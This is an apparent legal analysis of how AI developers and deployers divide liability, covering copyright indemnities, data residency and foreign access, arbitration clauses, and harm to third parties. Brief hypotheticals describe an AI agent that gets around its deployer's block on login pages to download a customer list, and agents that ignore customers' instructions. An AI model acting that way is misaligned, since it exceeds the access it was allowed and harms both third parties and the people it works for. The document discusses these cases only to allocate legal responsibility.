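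Microsoft extended the idea to general office work that September. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith and Nowbar (2023), Microsoft's president and its chief legal officer, promised that the company would defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customers used its content filters. They argued that Microsoft should deal with the legal problems created by Copilot's use because it charges for the product. Microsoft had defended customers against patent claims on the same principle for about twenty years.

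Google followed in October. In *Shared fate*, Suggs and Venables (2023) distinguished claims about how Google trained its models from claims about what the models generate. A training claim can succeed even if the model never reproduces any of the owner's work, but an output claim needs a particular text or image that resembles it. They said Google's ordinary indemnity already covered training, so only the promise about output was new.

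OpenAI announced its Copyright Shield in November 2023, and Anthropic's *Expanded legal protections* introduced a similar indemnity from 1 January 2024. *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* (Mollod, 2024), published that month, described copyright protection for certain business customers as standard.

The indemnities reassured nervous buyers and probably looked cheap to the developers offering them. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that the new lawsuits generally targeted the companies that owned AI systems, not individual users. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. Such counts can miss private settlements, but they suggest developers have paid little under these indemnities so far.

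### What the indemnities cover today

OpenAI's indemnity covers output for only some of its products. Its May 2025 agreement covers claims that "the Services" infringe intellectual property but excludes claims arising from customer content, which includes output. OpenAI's Service Terms extend the indemnity to output for customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not for ChatGPT Business or for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

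The May 2025 agreement also bars OpenAI from materially weakening the output indemnity without the deployer's written consent. Most of the contract's terms have weaker protection against changes.

Anthropic covers claims that a deployer's paid use of its services, or the resulting output, violates any intellectual property right, and its clause expressly includes training data. OpenAI's 2023 terms also named training data, but its 2025 indemnity clause does not, so a deployer sued over training would have to argue that "the Services" include the training data.

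Both companies list exclusions:

| Subject | OpenAI does not pay where | Anthropic does not pay to the extent the claim arises from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The deployer knew or should have known the output was likely to infringe | A use the deployer knew or should have known was infringing |
| Safety features | The deployer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant filter or citation feature | No separate exclusion |
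| Changes | The deployer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products | The deployer's modification or combination |
| Inputs | The deployer had no right to use the input | The deployer's input |
| Trademarks | The claim concerns trademark use in trade | Trademark use in trade |
| Other | The material came from a third party's product | A patented invention in the output, or the deployer's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law |

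### One edited article

Suppose the retailer asks a model for a guide to choosing a winter coat. An employee cuts one paragraph, rewrites the introduction and publishes the guide beside the retailer's own photographs. A magazine sues because three of the remaining paragraphs closely match one of its articles.

Most of OpenAI's exclusions depend on what the employee did. The knowledge exclusion probably does not apply if she had never seen the article. The retailer loses its cover if she pasted the article into her request without permission, or if the model fetched the three paragraphs through another company's app. The trademark exclusion matters only if the magazine also complains about the use of its name. The exclusion for safety features is harder to judge, because a retailer that left an optional citation feature switched off may have lost its cover without knowing it.

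The exclusion for changes is the most serious problem. The employee modified the output, and she arguably combined it with other products by placing it on the shop's website. Read literally, OpenAI's clause leaves the retailer without cover, even though the three copied paragraphs came straight from the model. But OpenAI also tells deployers to check output before using it, and a careful check will often lead to edits, so a court might read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI might also not want to be known for refusing such claims, but the retailer cannot count on either.

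Anthropic's words "to the extent" help the retailer because the copying was already in the output, so Anthropic should still defend the claim. If the employee had added a fourth paragraph copied from elsewhere, Anthropic could refuse to pay for that paragraph. The retailer should keep the original output so it can prove which sentences the model wrote.

Even full cover leaves the retailer with some costs. The indemnities pay for its defence and for what it owes the magazine, but not for reprinting a catalogue or for sales lost after the guide comes down.

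### Why copyright suits an indemnity

The developer chose the training data and can check whether the magazine's article is in it, while the deployer usually cannot inspect the data. If the developer adds one filter against close copying, it protects all its customers. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the developer is usually the cheapest cost avoider.

Many customers also face the same legal question. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes US copyright law on AI training as unsettled. In 2025 one federal court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, an exception to copyright, while another rejected that defence in a case brought by Thomson Reuters. The two cases involved different kinds of systems and data. Both contracts give the developer control of the defence, so if a hundred deployers face the same argument, one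 legal team can prepare the defence for all of them. The developer also avoids the risk that a deployer with a small legal budget loses and sets a damaging precedent.

An indemnity can become very expensive when one legal question affects every customer. If a developer indemnified 5,000 deployers and copyright owners won $100,000 from each, the developer would owe $500 million. Liability caps protect cloud vendors against this kind of loss. Developers presumably accept the risk because copyright owners would rather sue the company that copied their work and has the most money.

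### The $1.5 billion settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much an AI developer can owe. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that getting and keeping the pirated copies was not fair use. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs.

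According to the notice to authors, statutory damages could range from $200 to $150,000 per work. At the common award of $750, Anthropic would have owed about $362 million. At the maximum, it would have owed more than $72 billion, though the authors might have lost at trial.

Anthropic was the only defendant, so it paid for its own conduct and not under an indemnity. A deployer could hardly have known where the books came from, which supports leaving this risk with the developer.

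Anthropic still faces legal exposure after the settlement. Authors gave up claims about past copying for training but kept any claims about output and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed by early September, two of them by law firms concerned with fees. It also reports separate lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who had opted out.

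Anthropic has disclosed that its indemnities are uncapped and that insurance did not fully cover the settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A large developer may be able to pay the difference, but an uncapped indemnity from a start-up could be worth very little.

### Could developers cover other claims?

Defamation is similar to copyright in some ways. Suppose the retailer's assistant tells shoppers that a supplier sells counterfeit coats. The model may have made up the accusation, and only the developer can retrain the model. But whether a statement is false and how much harm it did depend on the case, so a defence against one supplier's lawsuit may not help against the next.

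Defamation is closer to copyright when a model repeats the same falsehood about a person to many deployers' customers. A developer could reasonably indemnify deployers against such claims, as long as the falsehood did not come from the deployer's instructions or documents. Loeb & Loeb's *ChatGPT to indemnify business customers for copyright claims* (2023) observed that OpenAI's Copyright Shield seemed to leave out defamation, and the company's current output indemnity is still limited to intellectual property. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes a German ruling that held Google liable for false AI search summaries. But Google had both built the system and published its answers, so the court did not have to divide the loss between a developer and a deployer.

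Discrimination is harder to cover because the deployer helps determine the result. If a bank uses a model to score job applicants, the model may be biased, but the bank chooses the criteria and the passing score. The bank also holds the hiring records needed to compare groups of applicants. PLUS (2026), an insurance association, asks whether indemnities for AI-based discrimination claims will be enforceable. Anthropic's exclusion for violations of law could also bar coverage, since a bank that loses a discrimination case has broken the law.

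A narrower promise might work. The developer could guarantee that changing only the name on a CV will not change its score by more than an agreed amount, and cover claims caused by larger changes. The bank would remain responsible for its own criteria.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* lists bodily injury and property damage among the risks that ordinary software indemnities already cover where relevant, and advises health-care buyers to seek cover for false output as well. As with refunds, a firm that sells software for a single purpose, such as calculating drug doses, could price an indemnity more easily than a general-purpose developer could, but one serious injury might cost more than a small firm owns.

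Liability for an agent's unauthorised act should depend on what each party did to allow or prevent it. Suppose the retailer tells an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent gets past a supplier's login page and downloads a customer list. If the retailer gave the agent a stolen password, the retailer should pay. If the retailer had blocked access to login pages and the agent found a way around the block, the developer is the better party to bear the loss, because the retailer had set a sensible limit. The parties would need logs to establish which of these happened.

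Current contracts rarely make that distinction. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that suppliers' disclaimers often extend to an agent's actions, while their indemnities are narrow and may cover only intellectual property. The deployer may therefore have to bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly. Anthropic considers rogue agents an uncertain legal risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), and is unlikely to promise unlimited cover for its customers' agents while it cannot estimate its own exposure.

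### Wider and narrower promises

Some contracts go beyond intellectual property. Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, a lawyer's guide to vendors' positions in 2026, describes one common pattern that offers indemnity for intellectual property alone and another that adds limited cover for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The guide is weak evidence of how many deployers get such cover, but it suggests that some vendors will negotiate. Fenwick's *Indemnifying AI output* reports that large buyers are pressing AI start-ups for more protection.

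CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, indemnifies customers against third-party claims over security incidents and privacy as well as intellectual property. A cloud vendor can control those risks by securing its own systems, so the indemnity is broad but does not cover the outputs or actions of a customer's model.

Smaller vendors may offer less than the big developers. 何 (2026), in *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款*, reports that many sellers of AI agents cover only infringement they knew about, and a customer can almost never prove that they knew. Some also define their software to exclude training data and output. They argue that they did not train the underlying model. That is a fair reason not to guarantee its training data, but they can still cover the data they added themselves and pass on any indemnity they receive.

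Anthropic's indemnity covers the business that signed the contract, its staff and its successors, but does not mention that business's customers. A retailer that buys its assistant from a software firm therefore needs an indemnity clause in its contract with that firm, even if Anthropic fully indemnifies the firm.

### When the deployer covers the developer

The deployer also indemnifies the developer, and OpenAI's terms require a much broader indemnity than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the deployer covers claims related to its applications, its customer content or any use that breaks the agreement. If the supplier in the counterfeit-coat example sues OpenAI, the retailer has to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap on the total, even if the model invented the accusation.

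In 2023 the clause covered the deployer's inputs but not its output. The broader 2025 wording could produce an odd result in the copyright example. OpenAI pays if the magazine sues the retailer over an unedited guide. But if the magazine sues OpenAI over the same guide, the claim relates to customer content, so OpenAI could ask the retailer to pay. The retailer would answer that the output indemnity should prevail because it is more specific, but an explicit rule would make the contract clearer.

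Anthropic asks the deployer to cover claims related to the deployer's inputs, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules, including use by the deployer's customers. An ordinary question about a supplier doesn't break those rules, so the retailer has a good argument that it owes nothing if the supplier sues Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that every output is related to an input. But the indemnity also does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's misconduct or breach, an exception that OpenAI's clause lacks.

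Some vendors write the deployer's indemnity specifically to cover AI agents. According to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, the software company Docker disclaims liability for an agent's actions, whether or not they were authorised or foreseeable, and requires customers to defend it against third-party claims over those actions. If an agent ignores a customer's instructions and a third party sues, the customer could have to pay Docker's lawyers as well as its own.

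## Do location and governing-law clauses carry over?

A German company that sets up an AI service can often choose "Europe" from a menu of regions. This choice determines where the service stores data, but not which governments can demand that data, which law governs the contract, or which law applies if the AI harms someone outside the contract.

The developer and the deployer can agree on where to keep the data and which law governs their contract, but they can't decide by agreement what a government may demand or what rights an injured third party has.

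### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013, US agents investigating drug trafficking applied for a warrant to obtain everything in a Microsoft customer's email account. Microsoft found that it stored the emails only in its Dublin data centre and asked the court to cancel that part of the warrant. A magistrate judge refused, and a district court later held the company in contempt. An appeals court sided with Microsoft because the statute did not authorise warrants for data abroad, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*.

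The Supreme Court took the case, but Congress changed the law before it ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 added a section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the new law, and in April the Supreme Court declared the old dispute moot.

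Storing data in Europe therefore does not by itself protect it from a US order served on a US company. Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the test is whether the provider controls the data. A company in Seattle can usually retrieve a file from Frankfurt as easily as one from Ohio. Signing with the vendor's Irish subsidiary probably won't help if the American parent can access the data. The Act probably reaches AI developers too, since it covers companies that offer computer processing to the public, and running a model at a customer's request seems to count as processing.

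The Act lets providers challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. But the Act's own procedure for this applies only to countries that have a data-access agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 and had not finished by the end of 2025. Without an agreement, a provider has to persuade a US judge to use their discretion to give weight to European law.

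In June 2025 a French Senate commission asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that, without French approval, US authorities would never receive French citizens' data stored in European data centres. He could not, PPC Land reported. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through the purchasing body for French schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* adds that Microsoft repeated its promise to challenge such demands. The promise has some value, since Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant for years, but Microsoft could still lose a challenge.

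The risk is small for the invented retailer, because few US investigators would want records of coat returns. A hospital or a defence ministry has more reason to worry.

### What European law adds

European law restricts when personal data may leave the EU. In July 2020, in Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States. The court found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

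Companies could keep using standard contractual clauses, terms written by the European Commission that commit the recipient abroad to European standards. But the court required the sender to check whether the recipient's national law allows it to keep those commitments. If not, the sender has to add safeguards such as encryption or stop the transfer. The same reasoning applies to data clauses generally, because a secrecy agreement between two companies does not bind a government.

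Encryption is less useful for AI than for storage. A customer can encrypt an archived file and keep the key, but a model normally has to process a request unencrypted to answer it.

The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It followed a US executive order that limited surveillance and created a special court for European complaints. A US company that certifies under the framework can receive personal data from the EU without further safeguards. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, so careful companies include the standard clauses in their contracts as a fallback. Neither the framework nor the clauses exempt a company from the CLOUD Act.

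As adopted in 2023, the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take adequate measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU, such as a retailer's supplier prices, where that access would conflict with European law. Unless a treaty covers the demand, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate, lets the provider contest it in court, and allows the court to consider the European interests at stake. The provider must then hand over only the minimum, and must tell the customer first unless a criminal investigation requires secrecy.

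A US search warrant might well meet those conditions, so the Data Act will probably slow some demands without stopping them. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a similar rule for personal data. If a US court insists on disclosure that European law forbids, the vendor has to break one law or the other. The customer's contract can't remove that conflict, but it can require the vendor to object and to warn the customer when allowed to.

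### Four places instead of one

Cloud residency clauses mostly concern where data is stored, but a request to an AI model involves more places. Suppose a shopper in Hamburg tells a retailer's AI assistant that she is returning a coat because chemotherapy has changed her size. The developer may store the conversation in Frankfurt but run the model in Virginia. Safety software may flag the message and copy it to a log somewhere else, and an employee in San Francisco may open the log. European regulators treat remote access from outside the EU as a transfer, even if the file stays in Frankfurt.

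Developers have a practical reason to separate storage from processing. They can put disks almost anywhere, but the chips that run large models are scarce, so they send requests wherever chips are free. Google Cloud offers a global address that maximises availability, but does not guarantee where the model runs.

For a European deployer, the main options are below, according to OpenAI, Anthropic's *Data residency*, Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*.

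| Service | Stores data in Europe | Runs the model in Europe | Records for abuse checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Yes | Yes, for supported models | Leave out requests and answers under zero retention, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's own API | No, only in the US | No, only "US" or "global" | Kept at least 30 days for its strongest models |
| Microsoft, models it sells directly | Yes | Yes, unless the customer picks "Global" | In the customer's chosen geography |
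| Google's Gemini models | Yes | Yes, for supported models at a European address | In the customer's chosen region |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes | Yes, with an EU routing profile | In the EU region that handled the request |

A deployer that wants Claude to run in Europe has to buy it through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists European options on Amazon and Google, and marks Microsoft's as "coming soon". In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, had banned Claude on Microsoft's platform because the model could run anywhere, even though the service had a Swedish address.

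OpenAI separates storage from processing most visibly. Its API can store data in ten regions, but the company promises to run models locally in only three (the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates). A London deployer can keep its data in Britain while OpenAI processes it abroad. OpenAI added European storage to ChatGPT in February 2025 and the option to run models in Europe eleven months later, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

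Even that option covers only the graphics chips that run the model. Other steps, such as extracting text from a PDF, may happen elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. If a clinic uploads a patient's letter, the text could therefore be extracted in another country before a model running in Europe answers a question about it.

Those terms are for ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers. On ChatGPT Business, which smaller companies buy, OpenAI keeps a copy of every request and response in the United States for a limited time, whatever region the customer selects. A small German firm could select Europe, believing its data would stay there, and still have all its conversations copied to the United States.

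Choosing a location also costs money. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional service on models released since March 2026, and Anthropic charges 10% more to keep Claude's processing in the United States. Either surcharge would add $2,000 to the retailer's $20,000 monthly bill.

Microsoft says that for its own European deployments, the employees who review suspicious requests are also in the European Economic Area. Deployers could usefully ask other providers for the same promise.

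An agent can add locations where data is processed, because the tools it uses have their own servers. Anthropic warns that its US-only setting does not change where a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive processes data. Search can also add locations. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, if a deployer lets Gemini use Google Search, Google derives queries from the requests and stores those queries for up to three days. The deployer cannot switch this storage off.

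### Stricter checks on the strongest models

The newest models can come with the weakest privacy terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies to the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and requires that requests and answers be kept for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Deployers of these models ordinarily cannot get zero data retention, although Anthropic offers it temporarily to some customers.

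Who holds the records depends on where the deployer buys the model. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their data with Anthropic. For every earlier model, the data had stayed with AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that AWS stores the records and does not pass them to the developer. Customers who use the same model on Google's platform still have to share them with Anthropic, according to Google Cloud.

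Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the extra logging does not limit Google's duties about data location. Those duties apply only to Google, so a deployer whose data also go to Anthropic needs to know what Anthropic has promised.

The 30-day rule also affects government access. For a deployer worried about US orders, how long the vendor keeps data may matter more than where the vendor stores it. If an order for past records arrives a week after a conversation, a vendor that keeps conversations for a month will still have that one to hand over, whether it is stored in Virginia or Frankfurt, while a vendor that deletes conversations immediately will not.

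Anthropic is introducing a scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. This would help most if customers also held the encryption keys, which AWS plans to allow on Bedrock. Otherwise, an American cloud company might still be able to retrieve the records.

A deployer can change its data terms by upgrading its model. Cloud customers rarely saw their terms change when they moved to a faster virtual server. Either an AI contract's residency clause has to cover future models, or the deployer has to check the terms again before each upgrade.

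### Irish law and American arbitrators

Governing-law clauses have carried over with less trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Irish law for deployers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, and California law for everyone else. European deployers are better off than many early cloud customers, who had to accept the law of a US state, as deployers in Tokyo or São Paulo still do.

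Both companies also require arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court. Their clauses differ in ways that could matter to a small deployer. The OpenAI column is based on the company's May 2025 agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time for informal talks | 45 days | 60 days |
| European and British deployers | One arbitrator in Dublin, under UNCITRAL's rules | One arbitrator from NAM, a US arbitration company |
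| Deployers elsewhere | One arbitrator in San Francisco, from JAMS, another US company | The same as in Europe |
| Hearing | At the place above | Remote, on paper, or in San Francisco unless both sides agree on another place |
| Many similar claims | Class actions barred | Class actions barred, but similar claims may go into batches of up to 50 |

A German deployer with a claim against Anthropic goes to Dublin, where arbitrators who know Irish law are easy to find. The same deployer's claim against OpenAI goes to an American arbitration company, whose arbitrator must apply Irish law, perhaps in a video hearing. A California court decides whether the parties completed the steps required before arbitration. OpenAI's agreement also names the Dublin courts as the exclusive venue for European customers, but those courts will hear few cases because nearly every dispute must go to arbitration.

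OpenAI's batching rule could help small deployers. It applies when at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. One faulty update can hurt hundreds of deployers at once, and few of them could afford to arbitrate a $50,000 loss alone, as they would probably have to under Anthropic's terms.

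Anthropic's clause is better for a deployer that needs a quick court order, because it lets either side ask a court for equitable relief, which includes an order to do something or stop doing it. OpenAI's exception to arbitration covers only small claims and orders to stop abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property. A retailer that believed OpenAI had wrongly cut off its assistant in December would have to spend up to 60 days on informal talks and then find an arbitrator, so the Christmas season would be over before it could get a ruling.

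Arbitration suits two companies that want a private and final decision, and courts in most countries will enforce an award. But AI contracts raise questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how badly a model has to behave before it stops conforming to its documentation. Arbitrators usually decide such questions in private, so other deployers learn nothing from the answers. This mattered less to cloud customers, because the meaning of a minute of downtime was already clear. Some statutes override arbitration clauses.

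### Where a deployer may use the model

Cloud contracts have long barred customers from serving countries under US sanctions. AI developers go further and list the only places where deployers may use their models. A country may be left off the list because of sanctions, local law or the developer's security policy. In September 2025, Anthropic also began to exclude companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by businesses from unsupported regions such as China.

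OpenAI bars the deployer and its end users, including anyone who uses the deployer's application, from using the service outside the supported countries, and it may suspend access if they do. If the retailer puts an assistant on its public website, a shopper on holiday in an unsupported country could put the retailer in breach by using it. OpenAI would be unlikely to suspend the retailer's access over that.

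A breach could also shift liability by bringing a third party's claim under the deployer's uncapped indemnity to OpenAI. Anthropic protects deployers against copyright claims only if they have used the service as its terms require, and those terms include the list of supported regions. The retailer can reduce both risks by blocking visitors from unlisted countries, although some will use software that hides their location. It also has to check OpenAI's list from time to time for updates.

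### A scalded tenant in Strasbourg

A hypothetical Munich company manages heating systems in apartment buildings. It connects an agent to the boilers' controls and gives it the tenants' names and repair requests. The model runs on servers in Virginia. The agent misreads a complaint about cold water in a Strasbourg building and sets the water temperature far too high. A tenant is badly scalded, and her losses come to €80,000. She has no contract with the Munich company or the AI developer.

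The EU's Rome I regulation determines which country's law applies to a contract, and Rome II does the same for harm outside a contract.

| Question | Law that applies | Can the developer and deployer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Their own contract | Irish | Yes |
| The tenant's injury claim | French | No |
| Tenants' personal data | The GDPR | No |
| Duties under AI regulation | The EU's AI Act | No |
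| A US order for the developer's records | US law | No |

Rome I generally lets businesses choose the law for their contract, so the Irish clause stands. The clause makes less difference than it seems to, because without it Rome I would usually apply the law of the seller's home country, which is also Irish law if the seller is the developer's Irish subsidiary. It does help the developer avoid German law, which reviews standard terms between businesses unusually strictly.

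Under Rome II, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs an injury claim. The tenant was hurt in Strasbourg, so French law would normally apply, even though the Munich company set up the agent in Germany and the model ran in Virginia. She can sue the company in France or in Germany, and the arbitration clause does not bind her. If the victim had been a tourist from Germany, German law would have governed her claim against the company, because both would have had their home there.

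She might also sue the developer, arguing that its model was a defective product. Rome II's special rule for such claims starts with the law of the victim's home country if the product was marketed there. A developer can escape that law if it could not reasonably have foreseen that its product would be marketed in that country, but this would be very hard to argue if its published list of supported countries included France. Liability law determines whether a model counts as a product and what the tenant would have to prove.

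Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy. If the agent had instead told the tenant's neighbours that she was a thief, a French court would have used France's own rules to decide which country's law applied. It might still have applied French law, but the two companies could be less sure of that in advance.

The GDPR applies because the Munich company is established in Germany, even though the processing took place in Virginia. The company needs a lawful basis for sending the tenants' details to the United States, such as the developer's certification under the Data Privacy Framework or the standard clauses. The tenant can complain to the French regulator and claim compensation in a French court if the company or the developer mishandled her data. If the company had chosen a European region, it would have had fewer transfers to justify, but the injury claim would be the same.

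The AI Act also applies to the Munich company because it is in the EU. The Act extends to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. It would therefore cover a Texas company running the same agent for the Strasbourg building, even if the company kept everything on American servers. The Act's duties are mainly for regulators to enforce, so the tenant would still need a claim under liability law.

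If a French court orders the Munich company to pay the €80,000, the company will want to recover some of it from the developer. Rome II would apply French law to a claim for contribution between two parties who are both liable to the tenant. But the developer would argue that the two companies' contract already divided the loss, and would insist on arbitration under Irish law. If the Munich company had paid €60,000 in fees over the past year, the liability cap would leave it at least €20,000 short, and the disclaimer of accuracy might prevent it from recovering anything.

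## What happens when an outsider is harmed?

The scalded tenant in Strasbourg never accepted the developer's terms, so the twelve-month cap in them does not limit her claim. The Munich heating company gave up much of its own right to sue the developer when it signed up, but it could not waive the tenant's right to sue.

An outsider who is harmed needs a legal ground for making one of the companies pay. Without a contract, she usually has to prove that a company was careless or supplied a defective product. Countries differ on whom she can sue, what she has to prove and which losses she can recover.

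### The airline and its chatbot

The deployer is the obvious party to sue first because its name is on the website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's real policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after the trip.

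Air Canada refused the refund and suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, and that a passenger had no reason to check one page against another.

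The ruling does not bind other courts, and Moffatt was the airline's customer, though an outsider to whoever built the chatbot. The tribunal did not need to identify the builder.

An English court would probably reach the same result. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a group of senior English lawyers expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. They think the model's developer is unlikely to count as having made the statements. A company can reduce its risk with a clear notice that nobody has reviewed the chatbot's answers, but few shops want to show customers such a notice.

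### England: who should have seen it coming?

Those lawyers belong to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body whose chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the country's most senior judges. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which the Taskforce published on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The Statement is not binding, and few cases about AI have reached the courts. But courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* points out. (One of that firm's lawyers advised on the new one.)

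The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that supply and use AI, but an outsider who is harmed will usually have to rely on negligence. She must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of a reasonable company in its position, that this caused her loss, and that the loss was foreseeable.

Whether a company owes a duty depends largely on how close it is to the harm. A radiologist who reads a scan with AI owes the patient the same duty as one who reads it unaided. The firm that built the AI tool may also owe the patient a duty if it should have known the tool made dangerous errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee or that others had not tested properly.

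If the heating company and its tenant were in Leeds, the company would almost certainly owe her a duty of care. A software firm that sold an agent designed for boilers might owe her one too. The model's developer would argue that it could not have foreseen anyone connecting its model to a hot water system.

The Taskforce is much stricter about AI that acts on its own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The AI's level of autonomy and the supervision it received, or should have received, would also matter.

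For a general-purpose agent, these two conclusions are hard to reconcile. A developer may not foresee a particular use, but it sells the agent to act independently in many uses. The result may depend on how broadly a judge describes the "kind" of act. Perhaps nobody foresaw that a model would overheat a shower in Leeds, but every developer knows that agents misread messages and change the wrong settings. Unfortunately, a developer that publishes reports of surprising behaviour makes the broader description more persuasive, and so may increase its own liability.

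The Taskforce's view of software updates creates a similar problem. The Taskforce suggests that a firm is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has already sent out updates to reduce a danger. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but doubts that it will discourage updates, because a firm that knows of a danger and does nothing is more likely to lose in court.

The Taskforce thinks, however, that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor deliberately misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI, the more extreme the case would have to be for either to be liable. The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will use its knives to commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused model could do far more damage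 than a knife.

### Proving the cause without the logs

A claimant in England normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. When AI is involved, she may not be able to work out what would have happened otherwise. The Taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards, much as the invented retailer reran its $900 refund with a different date.

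If the uncertainty exists because a company failed to keep records, a judge may draw conclusions in the claimant's favour. A deployer that deletes its logs to avoid trouble could therefore make its position worse. Zero data retention has the same disadvantage for a developer, although the developer could answer that its customer requested it.

Courts can also relax the test when several companies' mistakes contributed to a single harm and no one mistake was necessary or sufficient to cause it. It may then be enough that a company's mistake "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists this principle among the Taskforce's additions to its draft, and notes that judges already use it in industrial-disease and medical cases. The principle would suit harms to which a vague instruction, a weak safety filter and a careless reviewer all contributed.

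Some deployers have to pay even if they did nothing wrong. A hospital has a duty to its patients that it cannot pass to anyone else, so an NHS trust could be liable if an AI diagnostic tool harms a patient, despite taking every reasonable precaution. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the main form of recourse in English law.

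A software firm that adapts another company's model is in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Its customers may insist that it accept liability, while the model's developer refuses to accept any.

English law offers little help to a victim who cannot prove fault. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning the victim need not prove carelessness, but it probably does not cover AI supplied purely as software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has announced a review.

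### Europe: the model as a defective product

In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Victims have to prove a defect, their damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after that deadline. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old 1985 directive unless a later update changes it enough to count as a new product. Developers replace their models so often that the old rules will probably not matter for long.

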